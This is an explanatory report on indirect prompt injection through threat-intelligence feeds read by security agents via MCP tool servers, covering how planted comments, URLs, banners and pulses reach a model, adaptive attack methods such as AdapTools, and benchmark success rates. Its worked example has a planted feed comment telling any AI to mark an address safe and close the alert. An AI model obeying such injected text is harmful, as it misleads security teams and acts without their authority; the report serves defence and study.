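# Prompt injection through threat-intelligence feeds, and the risk of pooling many feeds in one tool server

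## Agents, tool servers and threat-intelligence feeds

Prompt injection through threat-intelligence feeds is a way of attacking the AI systems that help security analysts. A threat-intelligence feed is a regularly updated source of data on attackers, malware, vulnerabilities or hostile addresses. Governments, companies and volunteers publish feeds, and for many years security teams have mostly loaded them into firewalls and monitoring software. More recently, teams have begun connecting feeds to agents, which are language models that call tools in a loop and act on the results. An agent reads a feed as text, which can contain instructions or false claims as well as facts. Someone who can add text to a feed may therefore be able to change what the agent concludes or does.

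### How an agent calls a tool

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can't query a database or look up an address by itself. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in an ordinary program that sends it the user's request and a list of functions, called tools, that it may use. When the model needs a tool, it outputs a tool call, which gives the function's name and inputs in a fixed format. The program runs the function, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which then either makes another call or writes its answer.

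The model's context is all the text it reads at one step. It contains the agent operator's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions, and the tool results returned so far.

In *MCP Tools*, an article for the security company Elastic, Beretta, Carlock and Pease walk through one tool call in ten steps. A user asks for a summary of all alerts on a machine named "web_test". The application sends this request to the model with the tool list, and the model outputs a call to a function that fetches alerts, with the machine's name as input. The application may then ask for the user's approval before passing the call on. Two terse alerts come back, one about a high volume of bytes and one about a long-lasting connection. The application calls the model again with the alerts added, and the model writes that the machine shows heavy data transfer and possibly exfiltration (theft of data).

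Neither alert mentions exfiltration. The model inferred it, and such inferences are most of what makes an agent useful to an analyst. The user approves the call before anyone has seen the result, and none of the ten steps includes approval of the returned text. Even the approval of calls may be a weak safeguard. Beretta and colleagues observe that users of agents now tend to accept tool calls wholesale, though they give no figures.

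### What MCP standardises

Before there was a standard for tool calling, developers wrote a separate connection for each pairing of an application with a data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, replaced these with one common format. When the project announced the current version in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds inflate such counts, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of users, but MCP is clearly in very wide use.

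The official Model Context Protocol overview (2026) distinguishes a host from a server. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. An MCP server is a program that offers functions to the host and returns their results. This report uses the general term "tool server". The server may run on the user's machine or somebody else's. One host can connect to many servers, and it merges all their tools into a single list for the model.

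Most of the traffic consists of two kinds of message. In the first, the host asks a server which tools it has, and the server replies with each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the inputs the tool expects. The model chooses among tools largely by reading the descriptions. In the second kind of message, the host calls a tool by name and supplies the inputs. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these exchanges, a result can contain text, images, audio or structured data with named fields. A server that returns structured data should also return it as plain text for compatibility with older applications.

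The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's architecture description includes the design principle that no server should be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host, however, keeps the full conversation and combines what the servers return, so results from separate servers end up in the same context.

The standard mostly doesn't cover what happens to a result inside the host. The Model Context Protocol overview limits the protocol to the exchange of context and leaves context management and use of the model to each application. The specification requires servers to "sanitize tool outputs" but doesn't specify how. It also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but because this is a "should" and not a "must", a host that runs every call automatically still complies.

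### Alerts, indicators and enrichment

Many large organisations run a security operations centre, a team that watches their computers and networks for signs of attack. The team's analysts work through alerts, which are records that monitoring software creates when activity matches a rule, for instance when a laptop contacts an unfamiliar server once a minute through the night. Many alerts are harmless, and an analyst's first job is to work out which ones aren't.

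*Benchmarking LLMs in an Embodied Environment for Blue Team Threat Hunting* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a monitoring system flags odd requests from one internal machine to an outside domain. Investigators find that the machine had received a suspicious email with an attachment, and that opening the attachment ran a disguised script, which connected to a known command-and-control domain (one that attackers use to send orders to machines they have broken into). The analyst knows what the domain is used for only because someone else had already found and reported it.

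A domain of this sort is an indicator, meaning an address, domain, URL or file hash linked to an attack. (A file hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, which lets two people check that they have the same file without exchanging it.) Enrichment means looking up an indicator in outside sources to add information to an alert. An analyst doing this by hand pastes an address into several websites and weighs up the answers, perhaps dozens of times in a shift.

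The rest of the investigation depends on the result of the lookup. Liu and colleagues model an investigation as a chain in which each stage relies on the ones before. It starts with working out who is behind the activity, moves on to what they did and how urgent it is, and ends with the response. In their example, the team responds by blocking connections to the attackers' domain and cutting the infected machine off from the network. A wrong answer early on can therefore lead the team to block a harmless address or to block nothing.

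Software was doing part of this work long before language models were. Palo Alto Networks' *What is Threat Intel Management?*, the documentation for one commercial product, describes sorting through millions of indicators a day and exporting them to firewalls and monitoring systems. Conventional software of this type compares values and applies rules. An agent can also read prose, such as an analyst's comment or a news report, and relate it to the case at hand. At least some large companies are now building systems that use such agents. Adobe's *Building an agentic AI-powered threat intelligence platform* describes an in-house system that automates the steps from taking in intelligence to detecting attacks.

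### The example server

This report uses threat-intel-mcp, an open-source tool server by a developer with the username marc-shade, as its example throughout, because anyone can read the code and check how it works. There is no known attack on it.

marc-shade's *Threat Intelligence MCP Server* is an aggregating server, which draws on many feeds and returns their contents through its own tools. For version 0.3.0, marc-shade lists ten free feeds and four services that require an access key.

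| Source | What the server gets from it | Key needed |
|---|---|---|
| Feodo Tracker | Addresses of machines that control botnets (networks of hijacked computers) | No |
| SSL Blacklist | Malicious addresses | No |
| Emerging Threats | Addresses of compromised machines | No |
| Tor exit nodes | Addresses where traffic leaves the anonymity network Tor | No |
| blocklist.de | Addresses of attackers | No |
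| CINSscore | Malicious addresses | No |
| Spamhaus DROP | Whole blocks of addresses to refuse | No |
| URLhaus | Recent URLs that distribute malware | No |
| ThreatFox | Recent malware indicators | No |
| CISA KEV | The US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit | No |
| VirusTotal | Share of security products that flag an item, and their verdicts | Yes |
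| AbuseIPDB | A confidence score for abuse, and the number of reports | Yes |
| Shodan | Open ports, running services and vulnerabilities of a machine | Yes |
| AlienVault OTX | "Pulses" (bundles of threat information) and related indicators | Yes |

Entries in these sources don't all mean the same thing. The publisher of the Feodo Tracker list says its addresses belong to machines that criminals control. An address on the Tor list has only relayed anonymous traffic, which may have been innocent. Anyone who combines the sources has to keep track of that difference.

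The server offers 19 tools. Eleven are for everyday work, such as checking an address or a file hash, checking up to 100 addresses at once, or fetching the latest entries from a feed. The other eight, new in version 0.3.0, deal with formats and standards used in government and defence work. One of them maps an indicator to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Another keeps a log of what has happened to each indicator. Every entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so the log can reveal later tampering, but not whether a record was true when the server logged it.

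The server also grades its sources with letters borrowed from military intelligence. Government sources get an A, for "completely reliable". Commercial sources such as VirusTotal and AbuseIPDB get a B, and community lists such as blocklist.de get a C. Each grade applies to the whole source, regardless of who supplied a particular entry.

An earlier version of the program that collects the feeds is available in a public directory of MCP servers as Glama's *Threat Intelligence Data Fetcher*. Every 30 minutes it downloads the feeds and stores up to 1,000 entries from each. From a list of addresses, it keeps only the address at the start of each line and discards the rest, including comments. From the CISA catalogue, it keeps names and a short description in ordinary English. The program therefore handles both bare numeric addresses, which leave no room for a sentence, and free-text fields, which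 can hold arbitrary words.

Version 0.3.0 dates from early 2026. Its author, marc-shade, has since moved on to the much larger *World Intelligence MCP Server*, which has about 110 tools covering financial markets, military flights, elections and disease outbreaks, and takes in more than 80 news feeds. The older server is the better example here because it is small and covers only security.

### An ordinary lookup

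Suppose an alert reports that an office computer has repeatedly connected to 192.0.2.102. (This address is reserved for documentation.) The analyst pastes the alert into the agent and asks whether the address is dangerous.

The host has already given the model the server's list of tools. One of them, marc-shade's *check_ip_reputation*, takes an IP address as its only input and has a one-sentence description, which says the address is checked "against multiple threat intelligence sources". The description doesn't name the sources or indicate their quality, so the model picks the tool with no information about them except that there are several. The model then outputs a call with 192.0.2.102 as the input, and the host passes it to the server, perhaps after the analyst approves it.

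The server queries VirusTotal, AbuseIPDB and Shodan if the operator has set up keys for them. In a made-up example, nine security vendors on VirusTotal flag the address, AbuseIPDB holds forty reports with a high confidence score, and Shodan finds a remote-access service open to the internet. The server combines the answers into a single result with an overall threat level of clean, low, medium, high or critical. The host adds the result to the context, below the alert and the analyst's question.

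The model may stop there, or it could retrieve recent ThreatFox entries to check whether they list the address with a named piece of malware. If they do, the model could call the ATT&CK mapping tool, which accepts a short phrase of background as well as the indicator. The model writes that phrase and may well take the words from the ThreatFox entry. Text from one source can thus become the input to another tool within a single investigation, without the analyst typing anything.

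Finally, the model writes a verdict that the address is probably hostile, that several independent sources agree, and that the analyst should block it and examine the computer. The process takes perhaps a minute. The analyst reads a paragraph instead of three websites, and may never see the records behind it. If the agent also has a tool that changes firewall rules, it may be able to block the address itself.

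### Two other designs

Glama's *secfeed* entry describes a tool server that copies security feeds into a local database and lets agents search the stored text. Much of that text is prose, since the server collects not only vulnerability records but also security news from outlets such as BleepingComputer and Krebs on Security, government advisories, research papers and two blogs about the security of AI systems. It sorts items into ten classes of threat to agents by matching keywords, without a language model, so the same text always gets the same label. Because items stay in the database, an agent may read one long after it was published.

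Nullcone differs more from a traditional feed because agents can write to it as well as read from it. According to Drio's *Nullcone Threat Intelligence MCP server* listing, the service holds more than 890,000 indicators. An agent can submit a new one with a severity, a confidence score and a free-text explanation of why it is malicious, and all subscribed agents see it instantly. Other agents can vote that an entry is a false alarm. Once more than 20% of them do, the service marks the entry as a likely false positive to signal that it should be reviewed before anything is blocked. Agents can vote only after an entry is published, so subscribers may already have acted on it by the time the votes come in.

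## How retrieved text becomes an instruction

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text an agent retrieves. It succeeds if the model follows those instructions and does something that neither the operator nor the user authorised. The writer of the text has no direct access to the agent, which fetches the text while doing a task that somebody else set. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The recruiter triggers the attack by asking the model to score the CV.

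Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AdapTools*, put the attacker's problem as a formula. Let τ be everything that has happened so far: the user's request, then each tool call and its result. Let o be the latest result, p the text the attacker adds to it, and f the tool the attacker wants the agent to use. The attacker looks for the p that maximises

P(next action = f | τ, o + p)

where the plus sign means joining two pieces of text. The user's request and the attacker's text both stand to the right of the bar, as conditions on what the model does next. The attacker can't delete the request, only add something that outweighs it or seems to belong with it.

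### From planted text to tool call

The criminal who controls 192.0.2.102, the address looked up in the previous section, might manage to attach a comment to its record in some feed. Most of the comment would read like a routine note about a harmless scanner, but one sentence would be an instruction for any AI system reading it to record the address as safe and close the alert.

The comment has no effect until an agent retrieves it. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) points out that attackers have to work to get their text retrieved. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft's assistant Copilot, repeated its instructions under many topic headings in one long email, so that Copilot would be more likely to retrieve it whatever the user asked about. Attackers don't need to do this with threat intelligence, because analysts look up addresses that appear in alerts, and an attacker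 can make an address appear in an alert by using it.

When the analyst asks about the address, the tool server returns the record, including the criminal's comment. No software has malfunctioned and nobody has broken in. The host then converts the whole context into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. The sequence contains the operator's instructions, the analyst's question, the alert and the comment.

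The model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. It has learned, from its training text and from later training as an assistant, that a request tends to be followed by a response that carries it out. A sentence phrased as a request therefore makes compliance more probable, even inside a tool result. If the effect is strong enough, the model writes that the address is safe, or outputs a call to the tool that closes alerts. The host receives a correctly formed call and cannot trace it to the sentence that prompted it.

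The comment also stays in the context for the rest of the investigation, so it can influence a decision several steps later. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the effect may last longer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later.

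### Why labels and training don't create a boundary

Hosts put special markers around the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the tool results to show the model where each came from. Developers train models to give instructions from the operator and user more weight than anything in the tool results. This works much better than it used to, as the success rates below show.

But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and the rule that tool results carry no authority is only a tendency the model has learned. No code checks whether the model follows it. Training might cut the chance that the model obeys an injected instruction from one in three to one in a thousand for the kinds of text the developers anticipated, but leave it much higher for other kinds. David C describes training, marking and detection as attempts to "overlay" a distinction between instructions and data on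 a technology that has none.

McHugh lists several ways attackers exploit this. Some forge the markers so that their text seems to open a new message from the operator. A careful host can strip out forged markers, but ordinary sentences implying that the previous task is finished and a new one has begun can have the same effect, and the host can't remove them all.

A similar problem in databases, called SQL injection, does have a solution. Many programs look things up by sending a database a command in the language SQL. Suppose a website lets visitors search for a username and builds the command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by some SQL can end the username early, and the database will run the rest as part of the command. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a blank where the username goes and supplying the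 username separately. The database works out the command's structure before it looks at the username, so it treats any SQL in the username as text to compare with the stored names.

A language model has no separate slot for data. It receives instructions and data through the same input and has to interpret both to be useful. An agent can't summarise a threat report, for example, unless the report's contents influence its output.

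David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers should assume injection will sometimes succeed and limit what it can achieve.

It is less clear whether the problem can be solved in principle. Schneier (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is known to be impossible in the general case. One of his readers objected that the paper he linked to is about attacks typed by users, and that a model built differently might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection seems right, but David C's weaker claim, that injection may never be fully preventable, is enough for anyone deploying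 an agent today, because current models don't enforce that separation.

### Neighbouring attacks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the agent. This is a small risk for a security team whose agent serves only its own analysts. Whether an injection is direct or indirect depends on who wrote the text. McHugh notes that delivery concerns how content crossed a trust boundary, not whether it sits in a chat message. An analyst who pastes an alert into the agent may be pasting a file name or an email subject that an attacker chose. That is indirect injection, and it is awkward because the host will label the attacker's words as the analyst's own.

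Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing malware, whatever route the instructions take. Many injections involve no jailbreak. McHugh separates attacks that defeat a model's refusals from attacks that misuse permissions the agent already has, and puts EchoLeak mainly in the second group because Copilot had legitimate access to the data it leaked. Closing an alert is also a normal part of a security agent's job, so training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection against a comment containing an instruction to close one. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, so statistics that follow its scheme may mix the two.

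Instructions can also hide in a tool's description. Chu treats this as a separate threat, in which a malicious tool server looks to the agent like any legitimate provider. The server's operator writes the description, and a security team can read it before connecting and check later whether it has changed. Tool results differ with each call, and even an honest server can return a hostile one because it passes on text written by strangers. The rest of this report is about honest servers.

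### Orders, quotations and genuine advice

Security writing is full of imperatives, so the definition needs checking against some ordinary examples.

When a vendor writes "patch now" in an advisory, the text is an instruction from an outsider. An agent that reports that the vendor recommends patching immediately has correctly treated the instruction as information. If the analyst asked only for a summary and the agent starts installing updates on a live server, it has mistaken a sentence in a tool result for an order to itself. This is not an attack, because the vendor was sincere and was addressing human administrators. But prompt injection exploits the same mistake, and an agent that makes it with honest advisories will also make it with malicious ones.

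A research report may quote an injection to warn people about it, as McHugh's paper does. The secfeed server from the previous section collects research papers and two blogs on AI security, so its users should expect such quotations regularly. The quoted words are the same tokens as in the original attack, and a model may follow them if it doesn't treat them as a quotation. That would be an accident, unless somebody wrote the report as cover for the injection.

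The hardest case is a vendor's genuine repair instructions. Suppose the analyst asks the agent to apply the vendor's fix for a vulnerability, and the agent fetches the steps and carries them out. The agent is following instructions in retrieved text, but this isn't injection, because the analyst asked it to. If an attacker has altered one of the steps so that it downloads a program from the attacker's site, that step is an injection, because the analyst delegated authority to the vendor and not to whoever changed the page. The altered step may be worded just like the real ones.

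Whether a passage counts as an injection depends on who wrote it, what they intended and what the user had authorised, and much of that isn't in the passage. McHugh reaches a similar conclusion from the analyst's side and recommends that security teams classify injections by what the attacker was trying to achieve, since a model can turn many different wordings into the same action. A filter that checks only wording will sometimes block a genuine warning or let through a malicious repair step. Some hostile entries contain no instruction and only list a bad address as harmless. This is data poisoning, which a later section covers.

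### From the first demonstrations to AdapTools

McHugh's team at the company Preamble found the flaw in 2022 and called it "command injection". The developer Simon Willison independently named it "prompt injection", the term now in use. Both were describing attacks typed into an application by its user. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described the indirect version in *Not What You've Signed Up For* and showed that it could compromise real applications built on language models.

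Early attacks relied on stock phrases telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Models have become good at spotting these, so AdapTools tests how well attackers do when they study the model's refusals and adapt. Wang and colleagues assembled 3,691 records of agents carrying out harmless tasks that need outside data, along with 277 tools an attacker might want to trigger because they can leak data, lose money or damage a system. AgentDojo, a widely used earlier benchmark, has 629 test cases and 30 attack tools.

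The researchers first ran existing attacks and read the models' written reasoning to see why the attacks failed. Often a model had noted a security risk, recognised the injected text as a distraction, or remarked that the requested action had nothing to do with the user's task. Reasoning before acting also reduced the success rate of one standard attack on the small open model Qwen3-8B from 26.1% to 19.4%.

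The first of the AdapTools attack's two parts builds a library of approaches that work. A language model writes an injection, and the researchers try it on the target agent. If it works, they save the approach in the library. If it fails, another model reads the target's reasoning, works out how the target recognized the attack and revises the approach, for up to five rounds. Finally, the researchers merge similar approaches into more general ones, as long as this doesn't lower the success rate by more than a set amount.

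The second part makes the attack fit the task. The researchers count how often each tool follows each other tool in the records of harmless tasks, and use the counts to predict which tool the agent would normally use next. They then choose the attack tool whose description is closest in meaning to that of the predicted tool. If the task is to order coffee, for example, a money transfer will look less out of place than a file deletion.

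| Model | Best earlier attack | AdapTools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.3% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 60.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 37.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-8B | 47.4% | 69.3% |

These are success rates without added defences. The 18.5% that Wang and colleagues quote for GPT-4.1 is an average that includes runs with two defences. The defences cut the success rates of AdapTools roughly in half and those of the older attacks by more. Attacks also interfered with ordinary work. GPT-4.1 completed 66.0% of tasks without an attack and 44.8% under AdapTools.

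The models in the table are old, so the absolute figures are weak evidence of how an agent deployed today would behave. The effect of fitting the attack to the task is more likely to hold for newer models. Choosing a relevant tool raised the success rate from 21.4% to 26.1% on GPT-4.1 and from 52.7% to 60.6% on Qwen3-8B. The attacker needs to know which tool the agent has just called to make that choice, and Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the tool server and can therefore see the call. Someone who can only add a comment to a feed doesn't have that information but can guess most of it, because an agent that retrieves the record of a suspicious address is almost certainly trying to decide whether the address is dangerous.

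### Success rates against current models

In a November 2025 test by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to the news site The Decoder. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Rival models did worse, with rates of up to 92%.

Gray Swan has since built a different benchmark with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It has 1,804 attacks, spread over 37 scenarios, that people devised in public competitions and that worked on several models. The attacks are fixed, so the benchmark tests models against an attacker who doesn't adapt. The most detailed published results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 1.0% of the time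 with 15. The rate after 15 attempts was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others. When the agent worked through tools, as it would with a threat-intelligence server, Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%.

Figures from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable. In July, on an earlier, smaller version, Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, and Schneier pointed out how far ahead it was of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 20.0%. In September the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%. Between the two versions, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changed how it ran the Claude models.

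One also cannot calculate the risk from repeated attempts using the single-attempt rate. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. For GPT-5.6 Sol, whose single-attempt rate in July was 3.1%, this gives about 38% after 15 attempts, nearly twice what Gray Swan measured. This is probably because attacks succeed often in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. If so, an average over scenarios is a poor guide to the risk in any particular deployment.

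Attackers succeed far more often when they can practise. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, improves its attacks by trial and error. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. A newer version of Shade was trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, as the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The safeguards are programs that screen tool results before the model acts on them. In the browser test, they also block dangerous tool calls.

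| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, newer Shade | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen, Shade | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing, attacks developed on Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The same model can thus look almost immune or badly exposed, depending on the test. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In September, the newer Shade succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5 in coding, without safeguards. Anthropic considers this test highly permissive, since real attackers seldom know the exact setting they are attacking and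 risk detection each time they try. That point is fair for a company's private code but weaker for an open-source tool server that returns public feeds, because an attacker can install a copy and practise on it unobserved.

Stronger models aren't reliably safer. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model than Opus 5, limited the newer version of Shade to succeeding in 19.47% of attempts when Sonnet 5 reasoned before acting.

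Less is known about other companies' models. VentureBeat noted in March 2026 that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 included prompt-injection scores but didn't break them down by type of agent or show how they changed with repeated attempts. The September results describe the version before Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

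Willison (2026), commenting on a challenge in which some 6,000 attempts had failed, accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would suggest a true success rate below about 0.05%, but only for attempts of the same kind, and a more skilled attacker would try different ones.

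When a filter judges that a request to Fable 5.1 involves risky cybersecurity content, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened to about 64% of requests in Anthropic's test with the newer Shade. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A security analyst's agent regularly handles malware and attack reports, so it may trigger the filter more often than most agents and get the older model's weaker resistance to injection. Anthropic gives no figures for that kind of use.

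## Who can write into a threat-intelligence feed

The planted comment in the previous section depended on the criminal finding a feed that would accept it. Many feeds wouldn't, because they publish only numbers or because only their own staff write the prose. An attacker can plant an instruction only in a feed where outsiders can write records and those records can hold sentences, so a security team needs to check both to judge how exposed a feed is.

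The table applies these two tests to nine kinds of record. The last column is a rough judgement of how easily an outsider could get an instruction to an agent without breaking into anything.

| Record | Who can write it | Room for sentences | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP blocklist | The publisher, often from automatic reports of attacks | None, if the reader drops comments | Very low |
| URL list | Account holders submit URLs, but whoever runs the site chooses the wording | Some, since a URL can contain words | Low to moderate |
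| File hash | Whoever makes or submits the file | None in the hash, some in the file names and labels stored with it | Very low for the hash alone |
| Government vulnerability catalogue | Agency staff | A short description | Low |
| Community report or comment | Account holders, sometimes anonymous visitors, and attackers whose words reporters copy | Up to a long paragraph | High |
| OTX pulse | Any member | Name, description and comments | High |
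| Scanned service banner | Whoever runs the machine | Yes | High if the agent sees the raw banner |
| Domain registration data | Whoever registers the domain | Short fields, many of them now hidden | Moderate |
| News or RSS item | The publisher, and anyone it quotes or republishes | Whole articles | Depends on the publisher |

Feeds collect service banners and domain registration data themselves, without anyone submitting them. A service banner is the text that a program on a server sends to anyone who connects, such as the program's name and version. Shodan connects to machines across the internet and stores their replies, so the person who runs a machine can put text in its record by editing a configuration file. Buyers supply registration data in a form when they register a domain. Privacy rules now hide many of those fields, but the buyer still chooses the domain name, which can spell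 out words.

Exposure also depends on how much of each record the tool server returns. marc-shade lists only open ports, services and vulnerabilities from Shodan, so an agent using the example server should see much less of the machine owner's wording than an agent that retrieves full banners.

### What the platforms' rules allow

AbuseIPDB is a site where administrators report IP addresses that have attacked them. Its API requires a free account, but AbuseIPDB's *Frequently Asked Questions* also mentions anonymous reports. A comment can run to 1,024 characters (about 170 words), according to TheHive Project's *AbuseIPDB Responder*, the documentation for a tool that files reports. AbuseIPDB's *Reporting Policy* requires each report to describe the attack in detail. The site can remove reports and suspend reporters, but the policy doesn't require anyone to review a report before it appears.

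The site protects its confidence score much better than its comments. The score starts from the natural logarithm of the number of distinct reporters, which is 2.3 for ten reporters and 2.4 for eleven, so one extra account barely changes it. But a program that requests the reports on an address gets each comment in full, so one instruction among a hundred honest comments may be enough for a prompt injection to work.

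The developer of the tool server decides whether an agent sees the comments. AbuseIPDB's documented interface omits them from lookups unless the caller adds the "verbose" option, and the downloadable blacklist never includes them. The example server takes only the score and the number of reports, as far as marc-shade's list shows, so the comment on 192.0.2.102 probably wouldn't reach an agent through its AbuseIPDB lookup. Other developers have a good reason to request comments, because they describe what an address did. Snyk's automated audit *automating-ioc-enrichment* (2026) flagged an enrichment add-on for agents as an injection risk. The add-on computes scores from user-contributed data on VirusTotal, AbuseIPDB, Shodan and other services, and those scores can close alerts automatically.

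ThreatFox is stricter. Anyone can register for a free key, but a person reviews submissions by default, according to abuse.ch's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Contributors with a good record may become trusted reporters, whose entries are published without review. An attacker would therefore have to get past a reviewer, build a good record or take over a trusted account.

A ThreatFox entry can include a free-text comment. The sample responses in abuse.ch's *ThreatFox Community API* show the comment when a caller requests a single entry by number, but not in the list of recent entries. The example server offers recent entries, so it may never receive the comments. It would receive the tags, which can contain only letters, digits, full stops, hyphens and spaces. This limit helps against attacks that rely on quotation marks or other symbols, such as SQL injection, but it doesn't keep out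 plain English. A reviewer would probably notice a tag that was a whole sentence, though.

For the URL list, abuse.ch's *URLhaus API* requires reporters to have an account, though they can hide their names from the public. They may submit only URLs that are currently distributing malware, and should copy each one as it appeared on the network. These rules help keep the list accurate, but the criminal who hosts the malware can still put text into it by choosing the wording of the URL, which an honest reporter will preserve.

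Of these platforms, OTX gives outsiders the most freedom to write. LevelBlue's *Open Threat Exchange User Guide* (2024) explains that people can join with an email address and publish pulses, each with a name, a free-text description, tags and a list of indicators. The guide describes no review step. Members can also comment on other people's pulses, anonymously or not. LevelBlue counts more than 100,000 participants and over 19 million new indicators a day, too many to check by hand.

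A team's security tools automatically receive only LevelBlue's own pulses and those the team has subscribed to. Searches also cover the names and descriptions of other public pulses, so an agent that searches OTX for an address could retrieve a description written by a member nobody on the team has heard of.

### How text moves between feeds

Even when a feed is restricted to members, it can be unclear who wrote the text. Organisations use MISP, an open-source platform, to exchange threat data by copying records between their servers. *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues, 2019) describes a private-sector community that had 1,531 users from 761 organisations in December 2017. A record often passes through several servers before it reaches its reader, who may not know how the original contributor obtained the information.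 Members can also attach free-text comments and questions, which spread from server to server.

Public sources also copy from each other. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* is a security company's blog post about malicious websites aimed at AI agents. The same title appears on a site that republishes threat data, as OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, above a paragraph-long description credited to AlienVault OTX. The research seems to have gone from the blog to an OTX pulse to the third site. All of that text is legitimate, but a malicious description could travel the same way, and an agent reading the third site would have trouble working out who wrote it.

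News feeds carry even more prose. The unsigned article *Prompt injection via RSS* (2026) points out that attackers could put instructions in an item's title, description or body. It reports no experiment, but the point is hard to dispute because all three fields hold free text. An attacker would still need to control the feed, compromise it or get its publisher to repeat the text.

### What the example server's code lets through

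A tool server can limit what a feed can carry. For example, the earlier version of the example server's collection program, which Glama publishes, has separate functions for reading lists of IP addresses and lists of URLs, and a third piece of code for the CISA catalogue.

The IP function skips blank lines and lines that begin with a # sign. At the start of each remaining line, it looks for four groups of one to three digits separated by dots, and it saves only those. It doesn't check that the address is valid, so it would also accept 999.999.999.999. But the saved text is at most 15 characters long and contains only digits and dots, so it can't contain an instruction. An attacker could still get a harmless address onto the list, and the function would pass it on.

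The URL function is much looser. If a line begins with "http", the function saves the whole line, whatever its length, without checking that it is a web address. It would save the sentence "http is an old protocol" as a malicious URL. This doesn't happen in normal operation, because URLhaus publishes exactly one URL per line. But even a genuine URL can contain readable words. A path such as /these-words-are-part-of-the-address is valid, and a language model can read it as easily as if it had spaces.

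The program copies the vendor, product, name and description of each vulnerability added to the CISA catalogue in the past seven days. It doesn't limit the length of the text or inspect the wording. Reducing the description to a few digits would make it useless. The agent relies on CISA's control of the text for protection.

Strict parsing limits the damage from a dishonest contributor, but it would matter most if an attacker took over a provider. An attacker who could rewrite the whole Feodo Tracker file could send the agent false addresses but no sentences, while one who could rewrite the URLhaus file could send 1,000 lines of any length.

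Even the provider of an IP list can get a short phrase into the program's summary file. When a download fails, the program writes the error message there, and the networking library it uses can include a phrase from the provider's web server in that message. A developer who restricts a feed's data should restrict its error messages too.

### Attackers write part of the record by attacking

Attackers can get their words into security data just by attacking, because defenders record what they did, whereas planting an injection on a web page requires publishing or altering the page. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) lists log fields whose contents an attacker can choose, including requested web addresses, domain names, email headers and the usernames tried at a login prompt. Once those fields reach a language model, the attacker controls part of its context.

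Text typed by an attacker can go from a private log to a public feed. Fail2Ban, a program that blocks addresses after repeated failed logins, comes with settings for reporting to AbuseIPDB. In the configuration that AbuseIPDB documents, the report's comment consists of the log lines that led to the block. One sample comment includes "Invalid user oracle from 118.25.6.39". An administrator's software sent that comment, but the attacker typed "oracle" as a username.

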